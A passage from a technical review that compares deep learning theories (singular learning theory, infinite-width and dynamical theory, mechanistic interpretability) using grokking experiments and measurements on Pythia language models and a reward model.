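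The equation also assumes infinitely small training steps. The steps in ordinary gradient descent are large enough to matter, so theorists measured the resulting error and added a term to correct for it. Simon and colleagues report that, when every step uses the whole data set, a smooth path with an added penalty on the curvature of the loss closely follows the training of realistic networks. The corresponding correction for SGD exists only in more specialized settings.

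### The working assumptions of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study one finite network at a time, so they take no limit. But they rely on assumptions about how networks are organized, and Simon and colleagues list four: linearity, locality, sparsity and compositionality.

Linearity means that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of the network's internal activity. If a bracket network represents nesting depth linearly, its activity moves farther along one direction as the depth increases. Researchers can test this by finding the direction on some strings, using it to read the depth of others, and then shifting the activity along it to see whether the output changes as expected. The assumption fits some quantities less well. Days of the week repeat, so a natural representation is a circle, which needs two directions.

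Locality means that a feature or circuit is located in a particular subset of the network's parts. The usual test is to disable everything outside the proposed circuit and check that the behavior remains, then disable the circuit and check that the behavior disappears. But the bracket networks of Li and colleagues show that disabling a part can have the opposite of the expected effect.

Sparsity means that each feature matters on only a small fraction of inputs. SAEs are trained to use few features at a time, so an SAE will produce a sparse description whether or not the network's own computation is sparse. Its output therefore can't by itself confirm the sparsity assumption. A better test uses networks whose features the experimenter already knows.

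Compositionality is the assumption that complicated computations are made of simpler parts that one can understand separately. Gao and colleagues relied on it to explain their bracket circuit step by step. Their correct prediction about long lists is good evidence that the assumption holds for that one circuit, although they had trained the network to have few connections.

An asymptotic theorem specifies what has to grow for its error to shrink, but the four assumptions don't. If locality fails in a network, no one knows whether it would hold better or worse in a larger one. There is also no agreed formal definition of a feature, so when a search for features fails, either the assumption or the search method may be wrong.

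The best cases for interpretability can be bad cases for infinite-width theory. Vaintrob notes that in some circuits a single neuron has a specific role that no other neuron duplicates, with classic examples in image networks. This is the most convenient kind of locality for interpretability, but it breaks the mean-field description, which needs many neurons for each role. Evidence that one program's idealization fails can therefore raise the value of another program, so a funder who backs both is partly protected against such a failure.

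The empirical science of training proves no theorems and needs none of these assumptions. It does assume that a regularity will continue beyond the range where it was measured. For example, a power law fitted to small training runs can't be used on its own to predict the size at which it will stop holding.

| Program | What it idealizes | How to test the idealization |
|---|---|---|
| SLT: free-energy expansion | Data are plentiful enough for nL + λ log n to outweigh the remaining terms | Sample the posterior of small networks at several values of n and compare the observed switch between solutions with the forecast |
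| SLT: application to training | SGD reaches regions roughly in proportion to their posterior probability | Train from many random starts, count the solutions in each region, and compare with a Bayesian sampler, with all settings fixed in advance |
| Infinite-width theory: neural tangent kernel | Width is infinite and features stay fixed | Measure how far internal activity moves during training |
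| Infinite-width theory: mean-field limit | Each role has many interchangeable neurons | Widen the network and see whether its features settle; look for jobs that depend on one neuron |
| Dynamical theory: deep linear networks | No nonlinear functions between layers, simple inputs and very small steps | Compare the predicted order and timing of learning with those in nonlinear networks |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Features and circuits are linear, local, sparse and compositional | Use networks with known features; disable or alter the proposed parts and check forecasts on new inputs |
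| Empirical science of training | Measured regularities continue at larger scale | Publish a forecast for a larger training run before it starts |

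## Experiments on small networks where the answer is known

In modular addition, sums wrap around at a fixed number P, so when P = 113, 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives two numbers and outputs one of P possible answers. With P = 113 there are only 12,769 possible pairs of numbers (113 × 113), so researchers can train a network on some of them and test it on all the others.

Networks trained on only part of the table often "grok". They memorize the training examples early, do poorly on the rest of the table for a long time, and then quickly improve to nearly perfect accuracy. Experimenters discovered this in 2022, and no theory had predicted it. Researchers have since explained it with circuits, SLT, the physics of phase transitions and the equations of training, so it is a good case for comparing the programs.

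### The circuit

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a one-layer transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The network was trained on 30% of the possible pairs. It soon reached 100% accuracy on those pairs but needed about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to learn to answer the rest.

The network places each number on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. Its middle layers combine the sines and cosines for a and b into those for a + b, using the addition formulas of school trigonometry. Each possible answer c then gets the score

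cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

which is highest when c is correct. A single frequency separates the answers poorly. With k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, because 14 × 8 is 112, almost a full turn. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the same wrong answer scores only about 1.4 out of 5.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation by removing frequencies from the network's output. The loss rose sharply when they removed any one of the five, and it fell by 70% when they removed everything else. These tests could have failed, so they are good evidence for the mechanism.

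They then used the five frequencies to trace how the network changed during training. Their "restricted loss" is the loss when only these frequencies remain in the output, and their "excluded loss" is the training loss without them. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training data. From 1,400 to 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, so the circuit was forming even though the test loss stayed flat. From 9,400 to 14,000, after the circuit had formed, weight decay removed the memorized answers and the test loss suddenly dropped.

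Both measures require the frequencies of the finished network, so Nanda and colleagues could define them only after training. They also say they cannot predict when the jump will happen. Not every network learns this circuit. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the training settings led to a qualitatively different mechanism.

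### A choice between basins

A basin is a region of parameter space around a low-loss solution. The memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training data, so SLT predicts that the posterior will favor the one with the lower LLC. Grokking would then be a move from a high-LLC basin to a low-LLC one. The free-energy expansion can't predict when the move happens, because it describes how the posterior changes as the data set grows, while a grokking network trains on a fixed data set.

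In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues tested this account on two-layer networks with P = 53, 1,024 hidden neurons and a squared activation function. They trained the networks from 100 random starts on 40% of the pairs. The estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on the held-out pairs climbed, even though the estimate used only training data.

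A simpler measure would have marked the same change. Cullen and colleagues also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the total curvature of the loss at the current parameters. It peaked and fell with the LLC until the end of grokking. The two measures diverged only after grokking, which is the event most people would want to detect. Once accuracy had reached its ceiling, the LLC continued to fall while the trace began to rise.

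Cullen and colleagues also derived formulas for the LLC, λ. A generalizing network with K hidden neurons should have λ = K(3P − 1)/2, and a memorizing network should have λ between P(2P − 1)/2 and PK/2. For the network above, the generalizing formula gives 80,896 and the memorizing range is about 2,783 to 27,136. The generalizing solution therefore has the higher λ, which contradicts the account that it generalizes because its λ is lower.

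The generalizing formula assumes that every neuron contributes separately. If the trained network effectively uses fewer neurons, K is smaller. The generalizing λ falls within the memorizing range if the network effectively uses fewer than 344 of its 1,024 neurons, and below that range only if it uses 35 or fewer. The formulas also count different parameters, because the memorizing calculation freezes the first layer and considers only the output weights. The claim that the generalizing basin has a lower LLC therefore depends on the measurements rather than the formulas.

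The formula did correctly predict that the LLC of trained networks would grow linearly with both P and K. But the number of parameters, 3PK, grows in the same way, so counting parameters would have given the same prediction. The predicted size of λ is harder to check, because when Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of a single trained network with different sampler settings, the results varied by orders of magnitude. Comparisons within one training run are safer if the settings stay the same.

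### A first-order phase transition

In a first-order phase transition, such as boiling, two distinct states become equally favorable at some threshold, and the system switches from one to the other. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) applied this idea to very wide networks trained to equilibrium by Langevin dynamics. Before the transition, every neuron's weights fluctuate around zero. At the threshold, some neurons take on a feature of the task while others don't, much as droplets form in a vapor.

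For modular addition, the symmetry of the task reduces the theory to one equation with one unknown. Rubin and colleagues solved this equation numerically for P = 401 and 1,000 hidden neurons. As they lowered the noise in training, neurons with wave-shaped weights first appeared in significant numbers at a noise level of about 0.227, and the wave-shaped state was dominant by about 0.175. Between these two values, the error of the average output fell by about 30%.

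They did not train networks on modular addition to check these thresholds, though they note that the predicted weights have the cosine shape that Andrey Gromov found in earlier experiments. They trained 200 networks on a different task, a cubic function of 150 inputs. As they scaled up the networks, a sharp transition developed at a noise level near 0.18, and the distribution of the weights came closer to the theoretical curve. The networks learned the cubic part of the function from 3,000 examples, whereas a lazy network would need about 500,000. These results are good evidence for the theory of feature learning but weaker evidence about grokking.

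The transition happens as the noise, the amount of data or the width changes, not as training proceeds, because the theory describes networks that have already reached equilibrium. The modular-addition calculation also uses every pair, so there are no held-out pairs on which to observe a delay. It can explain why features appear abruptly when conditions change, but not why they take thousands of epochs to appear under constant conditions.

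Researchers also disagree about whether grokking is a first-order transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) notes that a sharp, delayed improvement doesn't imply a particular kind of transition, and cites work that compares grokking to the slow relaxation of glass. It proposes a test that varies the size of the system while tracking the network's internal representation, rules out a smooth change, and only then determines which kind of transition is left. The same test would be useful for SLT's account, since a switch between two separate basins is also first-order.

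### Why the features are waves

Dynamical theorists have tried to derive the circuit from the equations of training. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two-layer networks with 512 hidden neurons trained on addition modulo 23. Each neuron starts training with a random mixture of the 11 possible frequencies and ends with only one.

While the weights are small, each frequency in a neuron grows independently of the others. Its growth rate depends on its current size and on how well the phases of the neuron's input and output weights match. Training also rotates the phases into alignment. Larger components grow faster, so a frequency that starts large and well aligned outgrows the others. He and colleagues call this a lottery because the random starting weights decide which frequency wins. One can therefore use those weights to forecast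 the winning frequency in each neuron.

Their proofs assume small starting weights, training on every pair, and a squared activation function instead of the more common ReLU. To justify using the squared function, they trained a network with ReLU and then replaced the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x² or the absolute value of x, and dropped to about 4%, roughly chance, with x or x³. The network was relying on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, which the squared function also has.

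He and colleagues studied grokking experimentally, with 75% of the pairs in training and strong weight decay. The network memorized its training pairs by about step 1,000, starting with pairs that appeared in both orders, such as (3, 8) and (8, 3). Meanwhile, its test accuracy fell from 5% to zero. Weight decay then pruned the losing frequencies, and the test loss dropped. After about step 10,000, weight decay dominated and slowly brought the test accuracy close to 100%. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' account of a different architecture, but it only describes what happened in the experiment, and the timing doesn't follow from the proofs.

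*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) predicts the order in which a network learns different frequencies. In its theory, all neurons start out dormant. Dormant neurons slowly turn toward the direction that would reduce the remaining error most, until one group becomes large enough to affect the output and the loss drops. The network should therefore learn the frequencies in order of their strength in the code that represents each number. The paper tests this with P = 20 and a code made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the strongest wave first and the weakest last, and the drops in the loss closely matched the theory.

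The usual one-hot encoding for modular addition gives each number its own input. All frequencies then have equal strength, so the rule from Kunin et al. doesn't predict which one the network learns first. The lottery mechanism described by He et al. covers this case, because random differences at initialization break the tie.

Both groups write the weights as a sum of waves at the outset, which makes sense only because earlier experiments had found waves. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, derive the waves from the training data. They fix the first number and tabulate how often each second number occurs with each answer. In modular addition, adding 1 to the first number shifts the whole table by one place. Waves are the patterns that keep their form under every such shift, apart from a change of phase, so the main part of the training equations splits into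 a separate set for each frequency. If u, v and w are the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's two sets of input weights and its output weights, and their phases are aligned, then

du/dt = Cvw − δu

where C is a constant and δ is the strength of weight decay. The equations for v and w have the same form. The growth term is a product, so a frequency that starts too small shrinks away and one that starts large enough takes off.

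Wang and colleagues checked the simplified equations against a real network by starting both from the same weights, with P = 7 and 50 neurons. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and in 93% of those, the equations and the network settled on the same frequency. That is well above the one-third expected by chance, since P = 7 allows only three distinct frequencies, but the sample is only about 25 neurons.

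Their more interesting test uses a different operation, the bitwise xor of numbers from 0 to 63. The same calculation gives patterns of plus and minus ones called the Hadamard basis, and neurons in the trained network did concentrate on single patterns from this set. A mathematician might have guessed this, since earlier work had found similar structures for other group operations. Still, Wang and colleagues have a procedure that derives the form of the solution from the data before training, which none of the other accounts of grokking has.

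The derivation requires the activation function to have curvature at zero. Tanh has none there, and networks with tanh generalized poorly, as expected. ReLU networks generalized well, but the derivation doesn't cover them because ReLU has a kink at zero. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their approximation holds throughout training.

### Two tests designed for SLT

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) tested SLT on a network whose solutions they could list. Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. Their network compresses several features into two hidden dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them, so one can draw each feature as an arrow in a plane. They derived an exact formula for the loss and found that the loss is stationary when the arrows point to the corners of a regular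 polygon.

Polygons with more corners store more features. This generally lowers the loss and raises the LLC, so the free-energy formula predicts that the posterior will move toward them as the amount of data grows. Chen and colleagues found such transitions when they sampled the posterior. SGD also passed through the polygon solutions, moving from high loss and low LLC to low loss and high LLC. These results are some of the best small-scale evidence for SLT, because the theory identified the solutions and the direction of movement between them, and the experiments covered both Bayesian learning and SGD.

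The transitions can be found without the LLC, because the loss falls in visible steps during SGD and a plot of the arrows shows which polygon the network has reached. The experiment also doesn't show that SGD moves for the same reason as the posterior. The theory of Kunin and colleagues accounts for the same pattern of plateaus and drops in other two-layer networks without using a posterior.

In this toy model the LLC rises during learning, while in grokking it peaks and then falls. Both are consistent with SLT, which can favor a solution with a higher LLC if its loss is lower, and favors the one with the lower LLC when the losses are equal. A change in the LLC therefore tests the theory only if someone has also predicted how the loss will change.

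Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) then studied two small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*. One was a two-layer language model. The other learned linear regression in context. It saw example inputs and outputs from an unknown linear rule and had to predict the output for a new input without any change to its weights. The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training and divided training into stages at the points where the LLC curve leveled off. They examined what the network was doing in each stage only after setting these boundaries.

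The stages matched changes in behavior. The language model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer common phrases, and then built the attention heads that let it continue a sequence it had seen earlier in the text. The regression model first ignored the examples and later learned to use them. In some later stages of the regression model's training, the LLC fell while the loss hardly changed.

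Those later stages are the best argument for the LLC, because someone who looked only at the loss would probably have missed them. Simpler measures can detect the other stages. A test of how well the model predicts common word pairs shows when it learns them, and a test on repeated text detects the heads that continue sequences. However, a researcher has to know what to test for, which the LLC does not require. That makes the LLC useful for detecting unexpected changes, provided that it does so better than other general-purpose measures. In grokking, the Hessian trace did about as well. Nanda and colleagues also found that each phase boundary in their network coincided with a bend in the curve of the sum of squared weights, which takes almost no compute to calculate.

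Dynamical theory can predict stages for a simplified version of the regression task. Kunin and colleagues considered a transformer with linear attention and no other layers. Their theory predicts that it learns one direction of the input at a time, starting with the direction in which the inputs vary most. It also gives the loss after each stage and a lower bound on the time until the next. These predictions closely matched training in their experiment. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues measured stages in a more realistic transformer, but without a forecast of their number or timing.

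### Shared answers and separate ones

Much of the disagreement about grokking is about vocabulary. All of these accounts describe a pressure, beyond the fit to the training data, that favors the solution that generalizes. Nanda and colleagues say that the generalizing circuit fits the data with smaller weights, so weight decay favors it. Cullen and colleagues say that the generalizing solution's basin has a lower LLC. Rubin and colleagues describe a second minimum in the distribution of each neuron's weights becoming as probable as the first. He and colleagues describe weight decay removing the frequencies that did not become dominant.

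These statements are not quite equivalent. Weight decay acts like a prior that favors small weights, and a fixed prior affects the bounded O(1) term in the free-energy expansion. Treating weight decay as part of the loss instead puts the size of the weights in the leading term. Neither choice puts the direct preference for small weights into the λ log n term. Yet Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularization. To support SLT's account, researchers therefore need to show that λ adds information beyond a comparison of weight sizes, and the grokking experiments haven't separated the two.

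The importance of weight decay is mainly an experimental finding, and an engineer could use it without accepting any of the theories. Wang and colleagues trained networks with P = 113 on 80% of the pairs, after replacing a tenth of the training labels with random ones. Without weight decay, the network memorized everything and scored zero on the test. With weight decay of 0.0001, it memorized the false labels but also generalized almost perfectly. At 0.0005 it generalized without memorizing the false labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

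| Question about modular addition | Program with the most direct answer | How good the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| What does the trained network compute? | Mechanistic interpretability | A step-by-step algorithm that survived attempts to break it |
| Why does it use waves, and which wave does each neuron learn? | Dynamical theory | Derived for small starting weights; checked on small networks |
| How do features appear as noise, data or width changes? | Infinite-width theory | Thresholds calculated, but tested on a different task |
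| Which of two solutions that fit the data has the simpler geometry? | SLT | Measured during training; the formulas don't settle it |
| Which settings lead to grokking? | Empirical science of training | Mapped by experiment |
| When will the test accuracy jump? | None | Phases dated only after the run |

The rows also depend on one another. Dynamical theorists knew to look for waves because interpretability researchers had already found them, and the theorists' derivations then explained something that the circuit alone could not. This is direct evidence that the two programs complement each other. SLT is less closely linked to them, since nobody used an LLC measurement to discover the modular-addition circuit.

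Experiments on small networks can show that a quantity is measurable and that a theory can make a correct forecast, but they are poor evidence that the same quantity will matter in a large language model. Nanda and colleagues point out that their network solves its task with a single circuit, that finding it took a lot of manual work, and that their measures apply only to this task. The dynamical derivations rely on a symmetry of the task, in which adding 1 to an input shifts the answer by 1. Ordinary text has no symmetry this simple, and a large model learns many tasks at once. LLC estimates don't need such a symmetry, which is an advantage for SLT, but they depend on sampler settings, which is already a problem in a network with 1,024 neurons.

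These results should therefore raise the estimated probability of partial success more than that of full success. In the settings its equations cover, the dynamical program has the strongest record of forecasts made before training. Mechanistic interpretability has the best-tested explanation of a finished network. SLT has a measurement that works across several kinds of network without prior knowledge of the circuit, though in modular addition other measurements detected the same event with less compute. A better comparison would run all these methods on one set of networks, with every forecast fixed before training. So far, the groups have used different values of P, architectures and shares of the data, so even their timings for the phases of grokking are not comparable.

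## Measurements on pretrained language models

A pretrained language model has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Nobody can list the solutions it might have found or calculate its LLC exactly, so researchers judge a measurement by whether it agrees with other measurements of the same network. Much of this work uses Pythia, a family of language models whose developers released checkpoints (copies of the parameters saved during training).

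Ji and colleagues made the most direct comparison of SLT and mechanistic interpretability. They identified a circuit in Pythia-1B and then checked whether the geometry of the loss was consistent with it. Their answer depends on how one estimates the LLC.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

The standard estimator of λ, which Wang and Murfet also use, samples parameter settings near the trained setting w* and compares their losses:

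λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the sampled settings − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of examples, and β controls how strongly the sampler prefers low loss. The sampler draws each setting w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

where γ is the strength of a spring that pulls the samples back toward w*.

This works because, ignoring the spring, multiplying the average excess loss in a direction by nβ gives that direction's contribution to λ. Where the loss rises as a square, the samples spread out until their average excess loss in that direction is 1/(2nβ), so the contribution is 1/2 no matter how steep the direction is. Fourth-power directions contribute 1/4, and flat directions contribute zero.

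The spring distorts this count. If μ is the curvature of the loss in a direction, the direction contributes

½ × nβμ/(nβμ + γ)

When nβμ is 100, the contribution is 0.495 for γ = 1, 0.25 for γ = 100 and about 0.005 for γ = 10,000. In the modular-addition experiments, *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* reports a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimate for a single trained network. The estimate did not level off over any range of γ.

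The sampler is usually stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which uses small batches of data. If the steps are too large, the samples no longer follow the intended distribution. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested plain SGLD and a preconditioned version, which adapts the step size to each parameter, on individual attention heads at several points in training. The preconditioned version gave consistent curves over a wider range of step sizes. When its steps were too large, it returned invalid numbers, which are easy to notice, whereas plain SGLD could return a plausible but wrong LLC.

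### Compression as an independent check

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, checked LLC estimates on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the estimates with how far they could quantize each model, which means rounding its weights to a small set of allowed values. If a solution has a low LLC, many nearby settings work almost as well, so coarse rounding should do little harm. For a network with d parameters and a tolerated loss increase of ε, they derive that each parameter needs about

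(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε) bits

At different checkpoints, they found the smallest number of allowed values that kept the loss increase below 0.5, and plotted it against the estimated LLC. For the models they highlight, a straight line fitted a large range of checkpoints with an R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit.

This is good evidence that the estimates contain information about the network, but weaker evidence that they equal λ. The fits leave out some checkpoints. A loss increase of 0.5 lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 40%. This is far from the limit of small ε in which λ is defined, although other tolerances gave similar results. In the formula, the number of bits is also proportional to λ, while the plot uses the number of allowed values, which grows exponentially with the number of bits. Both relationships can look straight over a narrow range.

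Both quantities also rose during training. Any two quantities that rise together will correlate across checkpoints, so the comparison doesn't show that a checkpoint with an unusually high LLC is also unusually hard to compress. Urdshals and colleagues name sensitivity to sampler settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values as their main limitations.

### A bracket circuit in Pythia-1B

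Ji and colleagues chose a version of the bracket task with a known correct algorithm. The model reads a correctly nested string with up to four types of bracket and has to predict the next closing bracket, which must match the most recent unmatched opener. A program would solve this with a stack, adding each opener to the end of a list and removing the last one when a closer arrives.

Pythia-1B learned the skill only partially. Its top prediction was correct at 59.5% of the positions where a closer came next. About 77% of the errors were opening brackets, which are usually also legal at that point. If the model could choose only among the four closers, it would be right 86% of the time.

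The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that processes each position separately. That makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues searched for the circuit by interventions alone, mainly by ablation, which means replacing a component's output with zero or an average and measuring the effect. They assigned 26 components to five stages:

1. The first layer's MLP and eight heads encode each token.
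2. Five MLPs and three heads in the next layers update the stack.
3. Five later heads read off the type of bracket that needs closing.
4. One MLP converts that type into the matching closer.
5. The last three MLPs shape the final prediction.

To test this account, the researchers found the 24 directions of internal activity that represent the contents of the stack and removed them from the components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. Keeping only the directions specified in the account preserved about 76% of the model's preference for the correct closer over a wrong one. The circuit therefore explains most but not all of the behavior on this task.

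### Fisher information and what the LLC might add

The Fisher information describes how quickly a model's predictions change as its parameters move. For a small displacement u, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is approximately

½ uᵀFu

where F is the Fisher matrix. Each eigenvalue of F gives the curvature in one direction, and the sum of the eigenvalues is the trace.

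Suppose a component has three directions with curvatures 100, 1 and 0. Its trace is the sum of these, 101. If the loss is purely quadratic, its LLC is 1, because two directions are constrained and each contributes a half. Doubling the largest curvature raises the trace to 201 but leaves the LLC at 1, because the LLC here depends only on how many directions are constrained, not on how strongly.

Researchers already used Fisher information to rank parameters by importance before anyone estimated LLCs in transformers. If an LLC estimate only repackages the Fisher matrix, the additional theory about singularities contributes little to the measurement. For a quadratic loss, the estimate is

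½ Σ τr²μᵢ/(1 + τr²μᵢ)

where τ plays the role of nβ, r is the typical size of the displacements, and the μᵢ are the eigenvalues. When τr² is small, this is just a multiple of the trace. When τr² is large, it counts the directions whose curvature exceeds roughly 1/(τr²).

Ji and colleagues computed the Fisher spectrum of all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. For 33 of the components, they also estimated how much the fourth-power terms in the loss add to the LLC estimate. At τr² = 10,000, the median addition was 0.032%. The Fisher matrix therefore almost entirely determines the LLC estimate, as long as the displacements are small enough to preserve the model's predictions.

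The count also kept growing, about fourfold with each tenfold increase in τr² between 10,000 and 1,000,000, because the curvatures decline gradually with no gap between constrained and free directions. Vaintrob predicted this kind of problem from the gradual decline of singular values in trained weight matrices. The LLC estimate for a component of Pythia-1B therefore depends on the scale, and nothing in the measured range identifies one estimate as λ.

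### How far the sampler moves

The Fisher matrix is relevant only if the samples stay near the trained parameters. Ji and colleagues defined an acceptable region where the predictions change by at most 0.02 nats of KL divergence and other conditions hold. They ran plain SGLD on five components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints each.

With the settings of a widely used LLC software package, the chains ended with weights displaced by about three times their typical size, or seven times with a larger step. None of the 48 chains at either step size ended inside the region. The estimated LLC was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, though a true LLC cannot be negative. The gradient steps had fine-tuned the model on the test strings, so the average loss fell below its starting value.

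A stronger spring doesn't solve the problem, because holding the weights within 5% of their typical size takes a spring strength γ of about 700,000, and the loss then barely affects where the samples go. Ji and colleagues instead drew random displacements of a chosen size, discarded those outside the region, and reweighted the rest.

They also ran a large sweep with a weaker spring, in which the sampling nearly destroyed the whole model. At the final checkpoint, its loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56, close to the 10.83 that uniform guessing among its 50,304 tokens would give. When every sample is about this bad, the estimate is roughly a constant minus the model's original loss. The whole-model estimates did follow the loss curve turned upside down, with a correlation of 0.99. An LLC curve that shows the stages of training can therefore be an upside-down copy of the loss curve,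 and the simplest check is to report the sampled models' loss alongside it.

These failures don't necessarily apply to every published LLC. Ji and colleagues tested plain SGLD with short chains on bracket strings, while Urdshals and colleagues used a preconditioned sampler on ordinary text. But LLC studies of large models now need to show that their samples still behave like the original model.

### Did the geometry match the circuit?

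At the final checkpoint, LLC estimates for the 144 components had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of ablating each component. The correlation was 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the heads. The sampler stayed close to the trained parameters, at a setting where the LLC estimate is almost proportional to the Fisher trace. The estimate and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.997, so the result supports a link between curvature and causal effect but does not show that the LLC adds information beyond curvature.

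The ranking also depended on the units in which the sampler measured displacements. In the main analysis, Ji and colleagues scaled each displacement to the typical size of the weights. Using the same absolute scale for every weight raised the correlation to 0.86. Such choices affect every finite measurement of λ, though not its limiting value.

They tested whether geometry and causal role change at the same times by comparing changes between successive checkpoints, adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The median partial rank correlation between changes in a component's Fisher trace and changes in its ablation effect was 0.51. The correlation was positive for 97% of components, and the result was similar on fresh input strings.

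If a component's geometry followed the rest of the model as closely as it followed the component's own effect, that would be evidence against a specific link between geometry and effect. The Fisher trace nearly showed this pattern. The table gives the median correlation for three geometric measures.

| Measure | With the component's own ablation effect | With the typical ablation effect across the model | With own effect, circuit components only |
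|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Gain Fisher | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 |

The Fisher trace retains some component-specific signal. Pairing a component's trace with the effect of a random other component gave only 0.26, and for 82% of components, the trace matched the component's own effect better than it matched most others. But a single component's trace mainly reflects the model as a whole. When Ji and colleagues divided the changes in the trace among their sources, the component's own weights accounted for only 21%. The rest came from earlier layers, which change the component's input, and later layers, which change how the model uses its output.

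The count of constrained directions is conceptually closest to the LLC. It is specific to each component but nearly useless on the circuit, where its correlation was 0.09, compared with 0.47 for the other components. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that the data already constrain, which increases the curvature in those directions but not the count. This is a problem for the plan to use the LLC to detect when a circuit grows.

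The gain Fisher has by far the highest correlation. It measures how the predictions change when a component's output is scaled slightly up or down. Ablation to zero scales the same output all the way down, so the two measure the effects of a small and a large version of the same intervention. Their agreement is useful for estimating ablation effects but provides little support for SLT. Adding the gain Fisher to the controls reduced the Fisher trace's correlation to 0.07.

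The study covers one model and one artificial task. The correlation at the final checkpoint was 0.64 on that task but only 0.16 on brackets in natural text, where it was slightly negative among the heads. The circuit generalized somewhat better. Removing the stack directions reduced accuracy on natural text from 83.6% to 58.2%, although this test covered only 177 positions.

### Susceptibilities

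A susceptibility measures how some property of a network would respond if one training example counted for more. Let φ be the property, such as the loss on a benchmark, and let ℓ be the loss on the example. Then

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where L is the average training loss and the covariance is over sampled parameter settings. If the settings that do well on the example also have a low φ, then giving the example more weight should lower φ. The formula allows researchers to estimate the effect of every training example without retraining the network once for each.

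In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) used susceptibilities to look for structure in Pythia-14M. For each token in its context, they measured how giving that token more weight would affect each component of the model, then grouped tokens with similar responses. The 510 interpretable clusters they found included grammatical patterns, code and mathematical notation. Half of the clusters matched SAE features. Since SAEs use the network's internal activity and susceptibilities use its response to data, the overlap is evidence that both detect real structure. The other half could be structure that SAEs miss or an artifact of the clustering. Pythia-14M is about 500 times smaller than the largest Pythia model with LLC estimates.

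The largest application is to a reward model, a network that developers use to score responses according to human preferences when training language models. Reward models often prefer long, heavily formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove this bias from a model with 9 billion parameters by reweighting its 74,508 training pairs. They estimated how each pair affects the loss on three parts of a benchmark: an easy part where the better answer is longer or more formatted, a neutral part, and a hard part where the worse answer is longer or more formatted. They solved for weights that should raise the loss on the easy part and lower it on the hard part, and retrained the model with those weights.

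Accuracy on the hard part rose from 42.4%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing, to 56.6%. Accuracy on the easy part fell by about as much, as intended, and overall accuracy hardly changed. On the hard part, accuracy rose by 36 points for chat but 0.3 points for code.

As a side effect, accuracy fell by 44 points on the easy part of the safe requests, where the model should reward answers. Wang and colleagues used the weights to trace much of this drop to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and they confirmed this with an ablation on those pairs. The weights also worked, without new measurements, on models from the same family with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, which suggests that the weights reflect the data as well as the model.

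This is the strongest evidence so far that SLT's tools can change a large model in a planned direction, but it is weaker evidence for the theory behind them. The covariance formula holds for any posterior, singular or not. It is closely related to influence functions, an older method for estimating the effect of training examples, and is exact only for tiny changes in the weights. Wang and colleagues made large changes, even reversing the preference in about 5% of pairs, and chose the target and strength by trying several.

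### Circuit tracing in large models

Mechanistic interpretability has been applied to larger and more capable models than LLC estimation has, but it explains them only partly. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that by mid-2024 researchers could extract features from models with billions of parameters. Circuit tracing aims to explain how features interact, which is harder than finding them.

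In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced circuits in a production model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained transcoders, which are like SAEs but approximate what an MLP computes, and replaced the model's MLPs with them. For a given prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph that shows how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

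Gao and colleagues point out that this method doesn't fully explain why an attention head attends to one position and not another. They also note that the connections between features are noisy when averaged over all inputs, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt. A graph can therefore explain the model's answer to one prompt without establishing what the model will do on the next. Accounting for a behavior with circuits built from SAE features could take thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections.

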